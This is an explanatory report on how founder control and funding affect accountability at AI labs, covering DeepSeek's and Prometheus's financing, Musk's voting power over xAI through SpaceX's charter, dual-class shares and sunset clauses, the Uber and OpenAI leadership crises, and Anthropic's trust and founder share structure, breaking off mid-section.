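# Accountability in AI Labs Controlled and Funded by a Single Founder

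## What a founder-financed AI lab is and what accountability means

A founder-financed AI lab is a research organisation that builds AI systems and gets its money mainly from one founder, or from companies that the founder owns. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, ran this way for about three years. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, financed the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle from 2014 until his death in 2018. Most other well-known labs turned to outside investors early, because few individuals can afford the computing hardware needed to train a large model.

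A lab's source of money matters for safety because outsiders usually influence a company by controlling something it needs. Investors can refuse further funding, customers can cancel, and suppliers of computing power can attach conditions to its use. A lab with a rich enough founder may need few of these people, at least for a while. In that case, voting control, legal requirements and the founder's promises determine whether anyone can still make its leaders explain themselves or stop them from doing something dangerous.

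### Shares, boards and purposes

A company divides its ownership into shares, which normally give their holders a vote and a claim on part of the company's value. Shareholders elect a board of directors, a small group that appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Companies can separate the vote from the claim by issuing shares with no vote, or super-voting shares that carry several votes instead of one. Anyone with more than half of the votes can normally choose the whole board and, through the board, the chief executive.

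In Delaware, the American state where many large companies register, directors have two main legal duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. They owe neither duty to the public. Public benefit corporations partly address this, because they are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Shareholders still elect the board of such a company unless its charter (its founding document) gives that power to someone else.

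A nonprofit has no owners. Its board must use its property for a stated charitable purpose, and in many nonprofits the sitting directors choose their own successors. A foundation, in the usual American sense, is a nonprofit that holds a fund, often from one family, and gives money away. The OpenAI Foundation is unusual because it also controls a company. A founder who funds a nonprofit has no shares to vote, but may still have influence by chairing the board, holding a right to appoint its members, or being the donor it relies on to pay salaries.

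### Who pays and who votes

A founder-controlled lab is one in which a single founder holds enough votes or appointment rights to decide who runs it, whoever supplies the money. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta, although other shareholders own most of the company. A lab's control and funding can change over time, so the table below classifies seven labs by date.

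| | One founder decides who runs the lab | No single founder decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Money mainly from one founder** | Ai2, 2014–2018; DeepSeek, 2023 to June 2026; Project Prometheus, late 2024 to June 2026 (probably) | OpenAI, 2015–2018 (borderline) |
| **Money mainly from others** | Meta, since its 2012 stock market listing; xAI, since 2023; DeepSeek, since June 2026; Project Prometheus, since June 2026 (probably) | OpenAI, since 2019; Anthropic, since 2021 |

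Several of these placements are judgment calls. Ai2 was a nonprofit, so Allen had no shares in it, but he controlled it in practice because he picked its first chief executive and paid for its work. Elon Musk was the largest of several donors to OpenAI in its early years as a nonprofit, but he did not control its board. His later company, xAI, raised most of its money from outside investors and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Musk controls SpaceX, but it has many other shareholders. A reader who regards SpaceX as Musk's own firm would move xAI up a row.

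DeepSeek moved to a different category with its first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang put in about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan himself. Outsiders supplied the larger part but gained almost no say. According to press accounts gathered in 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026), Liang has all the votes, with an exception for one state fund, though DeepSeek had not confirmed these terms. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a later round of nearly $16 billion that brought in more technology companies and state-backed institutions.

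Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets its investors choose the whole board. At Anthropic, a majority of the directors are elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. At OpenAI, the foundation appoints the directors. Investors still have some leverage over both companies because both need much more capital. Investors in a founder-controlled company have the same leverage while the founder needs their money, but they cannot vote the founder out. A founder who holds the votes and also funds the company faces neither pressure from investors nor the risk of being voted out.

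### Project Prometheus and other labs active in 2026

The newest large example is Prometheus (formerly Project Prometheus), which Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the scientist Vik Bajaj started in late 2024. It is building AI tools to design and manufacture physical objects such as jet engines and chips. Bezos and Bajaj are its co-chief executives.

The share of the money that came from Bezos is not public. GeekWire (2026) reported that he was the largest backer of the first round, which raised $6.2 billion. In a June 2026 interview with CNBC (2026), Bezos agreed that he had contributed much of that round and said he had also invested in the second, but he gave no amount for either. The second round raised $12 billion and valued the company at about $41 billion. Hoffman (2026) lists JPMorgan, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and two venture capital firms among the other backers.

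The two rounds total $18.2 billion, so Bezos would have had to put in $9.1 billion to supply half. Because he did not fund all of the $6.2 billion first round, he would have had to put more than $2.9 billion into the second. He could afford that, but he has said nothing in public to suggest he did it. An article by the Chinese technology writer 宇航猿 (2026), *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”*, gives a lower total of about $14.5 billion. That would leave only $2.5 billion for everything before the second round, which does not fit with a $6.2 billion first round.

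It is even less clear who holds the votes. Twelve billion dollars at a valuation of $41 billion buys less than a third of a company, so the founders, staff and first-round backers together probably still own most of Prometheus. Bezos therefore likely has control, but this is not certain because Bajaj and others may hold large stakes, which is why the table says "probably". According to AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), which carries reporting by Reuters, an early offer letter proposed giving the researchers Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik a 35 per cent stake between them, and Anandkumar a seat on the board. Under the plan in the letter, investors including Bezos would provide more than $2 billion. The two researchers turned the offer down, so the letter is weak evidence about who owns the company today, but it suggests that Bezos was never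 meant to be the only investor.

Bezos alone financed his rocket company, Blue Origin, by selling Amazon shares. GeekWire contrasted this with Prometheus when Prometheus announced its outside investors. Bezos told CNBC that a big part of the money Prometheus had raised went to computing power, and that creating its training data was also very expensive. Prometheus buys computing from several suppliers, including Amazon's cloud business, and Bezos described any dealings with Amazon as arm's length.

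Prometheus had about 250 staff in November 2026, up from 150 in June, but no product on public sale. It now has investors who can ask questions, but its first known customer, Blue Origin, belongs to one of its founders. Blue Origin was testing the tools privately on two projects and is the only early user that 宇航猿 names.

Other founders have shown interest in the model. Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb, planned in June 2026 to back a new lab working on how people interact with AI (Dina, 2026, *Chesky plans AI lab, entering competition with Altman's OpenAI*). The plan leaves open how much of the money would be his. DeepSeek and Ai2 are still operating, but DeepSeek has outside investors and Ai2 no longer has its founder. As of December 2026, none of the labs in the table runs on one living founder's money alone. DeepSeek and Prometheus, which came closest, both took in large outside sums in June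 2026. Founder financing at this scale may be a stage before labs use other people's money while their founders keep control, though two cases are limited evidence.

### Accountability as a relation

In everyday speech, "accountable" is mostly a word of praise, close to "responsible" or "conscientious". Political scientists also use it in a narrower sense. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article by Mark Bovens about the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is whoever made the decision, and the forum is the person or body the actor answers to, such as a board, a court, a regulator or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

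The narrow sense is useful here because it separates a founder's character from the founder's position. Under Bovens's definition, a careless founder overseen by a strong board is accountable, but a scrupulous one who answers to nobody is not. The definition also helps identify which part of accountability is missing in a given case. For example, newspapers can question a lab's leaders and judge their answers, but no law obliges the leaders to reply, and newspapers cannot remove them. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, counts "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct" as part of accountability, so someone has to create the power to impose consequences before it is needed.

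AI labs often explain their conduct by starting from a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities a lab tests its models for, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and what the lab will do if it finds them. A typical framework sets a threshold for each capability and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses that threshold. Some also name the person or committee who makes the final decision. The lab writes the framework itself and can usually revise it.

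An imaginary lab can illustrate every part of Bovens's definition. Under its framework, the lab has promised to hold back any model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Its testers find that a newly trained model gives some help, but they disagree about how much. The chief executive wants to release it within the week, with filters that block the most dangerous questions. The chief executive is the actor and the board is the forum. The directors are entitled to see the test results and to hear why the filters are good enough. After questioning the testers and getting a second opinion from an outside biologist, they decide that the case for release is weak. They order a delay, and they can dismiss the chief executive for ignoring it.

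Now suppose that the chief executive founded the lab and holds most of the votes. The directors ask the same questions and reach the same conclusion, but the founder replaces them. The founder gave an explanation and the directors, as the forum, judged it, but the directors bore the consequence. If the founder also pays for everything, an investor alarmed by the dispute could not refuse to join the next funding round, because there would not be one. If the lab gives its models away, it has no paying customers to lose. A regulator could still act if some law covers the lab, and the staff could still resign.

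### The argument over founder money

Supporters of founder funding argue that it lets a lab be patient. A lab that depends on investors has to show them progress before its cash runs out, and a finished model waiting on a safety test earns nothing. A founder can accept the delay, or drop a product altogether, without defending the loss to anyone. Founders can also keep a lab on research that has no early market. Liang told prospective investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else, according to a source quoted by Jiang. An ordinary venture capital fund would find that hard to accept from most companies, because it has to return money to its own backers within a set number of years. Supporters see the commercial race as a large part of the danger, and a founder's fortune as one of the few ways for a lab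 to stay out of it.

Critics answer that a founder who needs no outside money doesn't have to persuade anyone else, and so can act on a mistaken belief for as long as the fortune lasts. Outside investors can refuse to fund a plan, and some will hire experts to look for its flaws. The same money that lets a founder wait for a safety test can also pay for a project that cautious investors would have refused. Nothing obliges the founder to keep waiting, either, and one who delayed a release can order it months later, perhaps because a rival has moved ahead. Outside investment also tends to leave public records. DeepSeek had published no details of its second funding round by 20 November 2026, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* had already identified many of the investors from Chinese company registration records. A lab funded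 only by its founder has no other investors for reporters to find and question.

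## How one founder keeps voting control

The simplest way for a founder to keep control of a company is to never sell any of it. A sole owner elects every director, can rewrite the charter at will, and has no other shareholders to object or sue. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only source of money until June 2026. During that time, DeepSeek was close to having a sole owner. No other arrangement gives a founder such complete control, but the founder also has to provide all the money. Founders who want outside money have to find a way to raise it without giving up the votes.

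### Super-voting shares

A founder usually keeps voting control by holding super-voting shares while the company sells one-vote shares to everyone else. This is called a "dual-class" structure, and Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both have one. Founders and other insiders typically get 10 votes a share, and sometimes 20, according to Fortune (2026).

Suppose that a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company's equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, and that every other share carries one vote. The founder's part of the total vote is then:

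10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*)

If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares has a majority of the votes when 10*s* is larger than 1 − *s*. This means *s* must be above 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. In a company with 100 shares, a founder who owns 10 casts 100 votes against 90, or 52.6 per cent of the total. A founder who owns 42 casts 420 votes against 58, or 87.9 per cent. If the founder's shares carry 20 votes each, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent.

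A founder's share of the vote can also grow without the founder buying more stock. Super-voting shares usually become ordinary shares when sold, so when early backers sell theirs, the total number of votes falls and the founder's share rises. Facebook (now Meta) gave super-voting shares to Mark Zuckerberg and other early holders before it went public in 2012. Wang and Binnie of Reuters note that voting power became more concentrated later, when early investors sold.

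A founder's share of the votes can rise sharply when other holders of high-vote shares sell. Suppose a founder has 20 of a company's 100 shares and early investors have 30, all with ten votes each, while the public holds the other 50 with one vote each. The founder casts 200 of 550 votes, or 36 per cent. If the early investors sell all their shares to the public, and those shares convert to one vote each, the founder casts 200 of 280 votes, or 71 per cent.

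### Elon Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX

xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of SpaceX, so whoever controls SpaceX controls the lab. SpaceX first sold shares to the public in June 2026, raising a record $75 billion (Michigan Public, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Its Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Its Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Elon Musk holds more than 90% of them.

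Published figures for Musk's share of the votes at SpaceX range from 79 to 85 per cent. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held 79 per cent of the votes with about 42 per cent of the equity. *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) gave the same figures in May. investingLive (2026) cited 85.1 per cent from the registration statement, the disclosure document SpaceX filed with the American securities regulator on 20 May. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, contains both 82.4 and 84.4 per cent.

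The figures differ mainly because they count different shares. Musk can already vote 1.3 billion Class B shares that will become fully his only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions ("unvested" shares). He also had options to buy another 350 million Class B shares. The June offering then diluted him slightly by adding new Class A shares. The amendment has enough detail to rework each figure:

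| Shares included | Musk's equity | Musk's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the offering, with unvested shares and options | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| After the offering, with unvested shares and options | 47.8% | 84.4% |
| After the offering, with unvested shares but no options | 46.4% | 82.4% |
| Before the offering, with neither | 42.5% | 78.8% |

The first two rows use share counts from 1 May and the last two use counts from 31 March. SpaceX did not publish the figures in the last row, which come from subtracting the unvested shares. They closely match the press reports, so reporters probably left those shares out. Reporters may also have used old numbers. Wccftech's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Stake Drops Slightly* gives almost the same figures, 42.3 per cent of the equity and 78.2 per cent of the votes, from a July 2022 SpaceX filing with the American communications regulator.

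Webull quotes Musk as writing on X that much of his stake vests only on "extremely crazy good outcomes for SpaceX". His 42 per cent of the equity would carry 87.9 per cent of the votes if all his shares had ten votes and everyone else's had one. His actual share of the votes is lower because he owns some one-vote shares and other insiders own some ten-vote shares, but he still has a safe majority.

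### What SpaceX's charter adds

A founder's voting majority can shrink if the founder sells shares or the company issues new ones. SpaceX's charter protects Musk against this by letting Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51 per cent of the directors, rounded up to a whole number (six on a board of ten). They keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Musk therefore needs only a majority of the Class B votes to choose most of the board, however small that class becomes relative to the rest of the company.

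Based on the share counts in the June amendment, people other than Musk held roughly 380 to 480 million Class B shares in the spring of 2026. If they kept those shares, Musk could sell all of his except a slightly larger block, about 3 to 4 per cent of the company, and still elect most of the directors. That is well below the 9.1 per cent he would need if ten-vote shares were his only protection. He would lose control of the remaining seats, because all shareholders vote on those together.

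An outsider could not buy a rival block of Class B shares, because the shares turn into Class A shares when sold. The exceptions are transfers to family members, certain trusts and similar recipients. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities that the charter permits. Class B holders must also approve any change to their shares' rights.

Under a separate provision, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that this provision "is not common". Boards can usually dismiss the chief executive, and a controlling shareholder who disagrees has to replace the board.

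The difference could matter in a dispute over a dangerous model. Directors with the ordinary power could dismiss the founder first. The founder could still replace them and get the job back, but that would take some time and would probably become public. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, and he could replace them very quickly because the charter lets shareholders with enough votes act by signing a written consent, without a meeting or advance notice.

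Nasdaq, where SpaceX applied to list, requires most companies to have a majority of independent directors and to leave nominations and executive pay to independent committees. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors, may opt out of these rules. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use some of these exemptions. They add less to Musk's power than the charter does, since he could choose the independent directors anyway. Their main effect is that the board need not include people who have no tie to him or the company beyond their board seats.

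### Lawsuits and shareholder proposals

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes still go to court. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, for example over gross mismanagement, and any money recovered goes to the company. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and a 2025 Texas law lets listed companies restrict these suits. SpaceX's bylaws require a shareholder or group to hold at least 3 per cent of the outstanding shares to bring one, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offering price.

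Tully concluded that only Musk was likely to own the 3 per cent of shares needed to sue. The company's ownership table lists at least one other holder with more than that, since funds run by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners own about 3.8 per cent of all the shares. But the firm's head, Antonio Gracias, is a SpaceX director and so might well be one of the people sued. Smaller shareholders may combine their holdings, but many large institutions would have to join them to reach 3 per cent.

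To win, a group of shareholders that got this far would have to overcome Texas law's presumption that directors acted in good faith, on proper information and in the company's interests. They would also have to prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A merely careless decision to release a model would probably not qualify.

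Shareholders at other companies often use proposals to ask for a report or a change of policy. At SpaceX, anyone making a proposal must have held 3 per cent of the voting shares for at least six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67 per cent of the voting power. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than a fifth of the votes, so nobody can meet the second condition without soliciting Musk. Director nominations are exempt, but Musk's votes decide those elections.

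The bylaws also control where shareholders may sue. Tully reported that under the May filing, all shareholder claims had to go to binding arbitration, a private process that replaces a court. The June amendment makes the Texas Business Court the first venue and keeps arbitration as a fallback if another court refuses to send a case there. It rules out juries and allows class actions only if the company agrees.

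A federal district court has upheld an ownership threshold similar to SpaceX's at another Texas company, but SpaceX warned investors that courts might refuse to enforce parts of its rules on courts, juries and arbitration. On 13 May, before the first public filing, California's public employee pension fund and the financial controllers of New York City and New York State objected to the plan in a letter to Musk and two of his executives. They called it the "most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale. The offering went ahead in June.

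### DeepSeek after June 2026

Liang reached a similar result at DeepSeek with simpler terms. Outsiders supplied about 30 billion yuan of the June round. Press accounts collected by 虎嗅网 list the technology company Tencent at 10 billion, the battery maker CATL at 5 billion, the internet companies JD.com and NetEase at 3 billion each, and a state AI fund at 1 billion. The remaining 8 billion or so came from investors whose names or amounts were not public.

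The outside investors other than the state fund have no votes or board seats, and they may not sell for five years. Most of them reportedly invested through a partnership that Liang manages. The managing partner of such a partnership normally votes all its shares, and the investors have only a claim on the shares' value.

These terms go further than Liang needed for control. According to the same accounts, he held 84.29 per cent of DeepSeek after the round, which would give him a large majority even if every share carried one vote. At the valuation Jiang reported, about 400 billion yuan, the outsiders' 30 billion bought only about 7.5 per cent of the company. Withholding their votes mainly protects Liang's control if later rounds reduce his stake.

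Keeping investors off the board also weakens accountability, because directors can ask for internal documents and question the managers. An investor with no seat has to rely on whatever the founder chooses to tell it. The lock-up prevents dissatisfied investors from selling, as they usually could. SpaceX's public shareholders have little say either, but they can sell on any trading day, and everyone can see when the share price falls.

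The state fund, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, is a partial exception. 虎嗅网 reports that the fund can vote on matters related to computing power, but also that Liang holds 100 per cent of the voting rights. Both can be true only if the fund votes on that subject alone. The fund paid 1 billion yuan for about a quarter of one per cent of DeepSeek, so ordinary votes would have given it almost no influence. A separate vote on computing power could matter much more if it lets the fund block a decision, but it is unclear whether it does.

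DeepSeek appears to have kept the same basic structure in its second round, in October 2026. Company registration records described by Yicai Global show that the round's investors also belong to a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan Enterprise Management Consulting. But a private agreement could give the state-backed investors rights that do not appear in the records.

Outside investors in the first round may gain some leverage in 2031, when their lock-up ends. 虎嗅网 warns that investors could then leave at the same time as staff whose share options have become free to sell, with the company's valuation under pressure. Until 2031, the investors can influence DeepSeek mainly by declining to invest more.

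### Objections to founder control, and the replies

In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel of Tel Aviv University argue that investors who believe Musk is the best person to run SpaceX should still worry about how he will divide the value he creates. He could arrange deals that favour him at the company's expense, or secure very large pay awards. They also write that the charter lets him take for himself any business opportunity presented to SpaceX.

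The charter, as the June amendment describes it, is slightly narrower than that because it excludes opportunities offered to a director or officer expressly and solely in that role. Musk could probably still start a new AI project in a separate company that he owned outright, and SpaceX's shareholders and directors would then have no say over it.

Musk's age is another concern. He was 54 when Bebchuk and Kastiel wrote, and they ask whether anyone can be sure that he will still be a suitable leader at 74 or 84. If he died, control would presumably pass to heirs or trustees whom SpaceX has not named. His incentives could weaken much sooner, because he can sell most of his shares and keep his power over the board. He would then bear less of the loss from a bad decision.

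Finally, the charter guarantees Musk's positions without requiring him to spend a set amount of time on them. Bebchuk and Kastiel recall the months he spent away from Tesla while buying Twitter and, later, leading DOGE, the American government's cost-cutting project. They are writing about investors' money, but a distracted chief executive is also more likely to miss a warning from a lab's safety staff.

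One reply is that nobody has to buy the shares. SpaceX disclosed the terms in its filing, so buyers who disliked them could stay away or offer less. Some may see Musk's freedom as an advantage. In *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, Tian (2026) points out that Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used similar voting power to fund decade-long bets that succeeded, but acknowledges that such power entrenched failure in many cases.

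This reply is fairly convincing for a large fund with its own lawyers. It is less convincing for small savers, for whom SpaceX planned to set aside an unusually large 30 per cent of the offering, according to The Next Web. It does not work at all for people who own no shares, because someone harmed by a model that xAI should have held back never agreed to SpaceX's charter and was not compensated for its risks through a lower share price.

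Defenders of dual-class shares can also point to returns. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports data going back to 1980, collected by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In the three years after listing, dual-class technology companies beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points, while single-class technology companies trailed comparable stocks by 2.4 points. The structure has also become common, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares.

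The large difference in returns is evidence against any claim that dual-class shares are generally a bad deal for investors. It is weaker evidence that founder control caused the gains, because founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, and their companies might have done well under either structure. Three years is also too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's concern about a leader who declines over decades.

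For AI safety, a more basic limit is that returns measure what shareholders gained and leave out harm to others. A lab could make its investors rich while putting the public at risk, and it would still appear as a success in Ritter's figures.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends special voting rights after a set time or event, usually by turning super-voting shares into ordinary ones. The event might be that the founder dies, leaves, or holds less than a certain stake. Lichtenberg reports, for example, that Anthropic's planned founder share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of Anthropic's seven co-founders remain in the company that holds the share.

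The election rights of SpaceX's Class B shares have no time limit. A clause that ended them after, say, ten years would let the other shareholders reconsider whether an ageing founder should keep control. A clause tied to the size of Musk's stake would stop him from choosing most of the board after selling most of his shares. Each would answer one of Bebchuk and Kastiel's objections, but neither would do much about how Musk spends his time.

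The effect of a sunset clause depends on how much of the company the founder owns. If every Class B share at SpaceX had carried one vote after the June offering, Musk would have had about 46 per cent of the votes, or about 40 per cent without his unvested shares. He would probably still have won most shareholder votes, because many small shareholders do not vote, but large investors acting together could have defeated him. At DeepSeek, Liang has an 84 per cent stake, so with one vote per share he would keep a majority until new investment or his own sales reduced that stake to below half.

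Sunset clauses are also slow. One that takes effect after ten years doesn't help directors who have a week to decide whether a model is safe to release. A charter could instead end the founder's extra votes after a serious safety breach. Someone would then have to decide whether a breach had happened, and the clause would be of little use if the founder could dismiss that person.

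## How investors, trusts and nonprofit boards check a lab's leaders

Founders who raise money on ordinary terms give up some power to their investors. Investors in a start-up usually want a board seat, and they negotiate vetoes over steps that could shrink the value of their stake, such as selling the company, changing its charter or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Some release their money in stages, only as the company reaches set targets. All of them can decline to join the next funding round, which is often their strongest threat because a young company may not survive without new money.

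The legal scholar Gad Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that dividing control this way helps founders and investors with different appetites for risk trust each other. The investors' rights exist to protect their returns, so those rights protect the public only when a dangerous decision would also lose the investors money.

### When investors want what the public wants

Investors have good reason to worry about an accident that would bring lawsuits, drive away customers or lead a government to ban the product, but they can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model, with a 1 per cent chance that the model does $1 trillion of damage and bankrupts the lab. The shareholders' expected loss is 1 per cent of $100 billion, or $1 billion, so they would expect to gain about $4 billion from the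 release. The total expected damage is $10 billion, twice what the lab would earn. These investors would approve the release, so giving them a veto would not prevent it.

Even investors who want more caution need a way to enforce it. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims about children's safety, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the issue at Meta's annual meetings. Their financial interest aligned with the public's interest, but they could not force a change because Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes.

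Staged payments can make a lab less careful. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as the lab put AMD's chips into service. If a lab with a revenue target holds back a model for more testing, it may lose the investor's next payment as well as the sales. Investors could instead tie payments to safety targets, such as a completed outside evaluation. Weiss points out that ordinary charters and shareholder agreements can already include vetoes that protect a social mission.

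The threat to withhold money also weakens once a lab has plenty. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November 2026 share sales, Zinner reports. That alone would cover the contractual commitments of about $70.7 billion that fell due in the year after 30 September. But its commitments over a much longer period total roughly $900 billion, so it will eventually have to earn or raise far more.

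### Uber's founder resigns, June 2017

In June 2017, five large investors in the ride-hailing company Uber demanded that its founder, Travis Kalanick, resign as chief executive, and he did the same day. Uber had been in trouble since February, when a former engineer published an account of sexual harassment that managers had ignored. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was suing it over trade secrets, and reporters had revealed that Uber used software to avoid local inspectors.

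The five investors held about 40 per cent of the votes. Kalanick and his allies had enough super-voting shares to stop them from voting him out. But Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and an open fight with its main backers would have made it much harder to raise more money. A founder able to cover those losses himself might well have refused to leave.

Kalanick also kept his place on the board and the right to fill other seats. In September, after one of the five investors had sued him over those seats, he appointed two directors without consulting his colleagues. The dispute ended only when new investors bought in and Uber gave up its super-voting shares.

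Uber is good evidence that investors can remove a founder who has the votes to stay, but weaker evidence that they make a company safe. The same investors had backed Kalanick for years while Uber ignored taxi rules and grew quickly, and they acted after the scandals had begun to threaten the company's value. Replacing him also did not fix the safety culture of Uber's self-driving unit. In March 2018, nine months after he resigned, one of the unit's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and federal investigators later criticised the unit's safety culture.

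### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's directors had much more power than Uber's investors. OpenAI had run its business through a for-profit subsidiary since 2019, but the board of its nonprofit parent controlled that subsidiary and chose its own successors. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the subsidiary and had committed up to $13 billion, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry’s risk*, yet Microsoft, the other investors and Sam Altman's staff had no vote on who sat on the board.

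On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They agreed within five days to take him back, and three of the four left the board.

Altiorem attributes the dismissal to safety concerns, but a law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety. The episode therefore tests whether a nonprofit board can remove a lab's leader, and only indirectly whether it can stop a dangerous project.

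The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make employees stay. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft made the threat believable by offering jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there.

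The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. No one can say how many signed for this reason. Some were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the board had explained so little.

If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a company with few researchers left, while the rest went to Microsoft, which has no charitable mission. Weiss argues that even directors whose interests perfectly match society's may give way if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's board fits this description well, but its mistakes also mattered. It gave Microsoft almost no warning and never published its evidence. It might have succeeded if it had won over senior staff first.

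### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans that would have moved control of the business away from the nonprofit. Weiss recounts that AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charity law there, to block the change. OpenAI negotiated with both officials and settled on a different arrangement in October 2025.

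The business is now a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received a 26 per cent stake, but it controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove directors. Investors and staff hold ordinary shares without the old limits on their profits.

The foundation has about as much formal power over the company's leaders as it did in 2023, and the staff can still leave. But when the new structure began, the two boards had almost the same members, so a foundation director who wanted to remove the company's board would mostly have been removing fellow foundation directors, often including themselves.

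The attorneys general are a more independent check because OpenAI made commitments to them as a condition of the change, but those commitments may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

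Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust, an arrangement it described in a public filing on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed. The public sale raised about $93.5 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, paid another $26 billion for non-voting shares.

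Anthropic now has five classes of shares, described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The "general vote" in the table covers most matters put to shareholders, including the election of any director the trust does not choose.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
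| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders own far less of Anthropic than they control. Lichtenberg reports that each has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5 per cent of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4 per cent, and the seven together own about a tenth. Elon Musk, by contrast, needed more than 40 per cent of SpaceX's equity to reach his share of the votes there. Issuing new shares cannot dilute the Class F vote.

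Outside investors lost a board seat when Anthropic went public. In early October, holders of ordinary shares elected two of the seven directors, holders of the investors' preferred shares one, and the trust four, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Zinner reports that the general vote now elects three and the trust four. Because the founders have 50.1 per cent of the general vote, they can choose the director whom investors used to choose.

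#### When Class F ends

A majority of the seven co-founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Seven people voting yes or no cannot tie, so public shareholders would decide a question only if a founder abstained or if an even number of founders remained and split equally.

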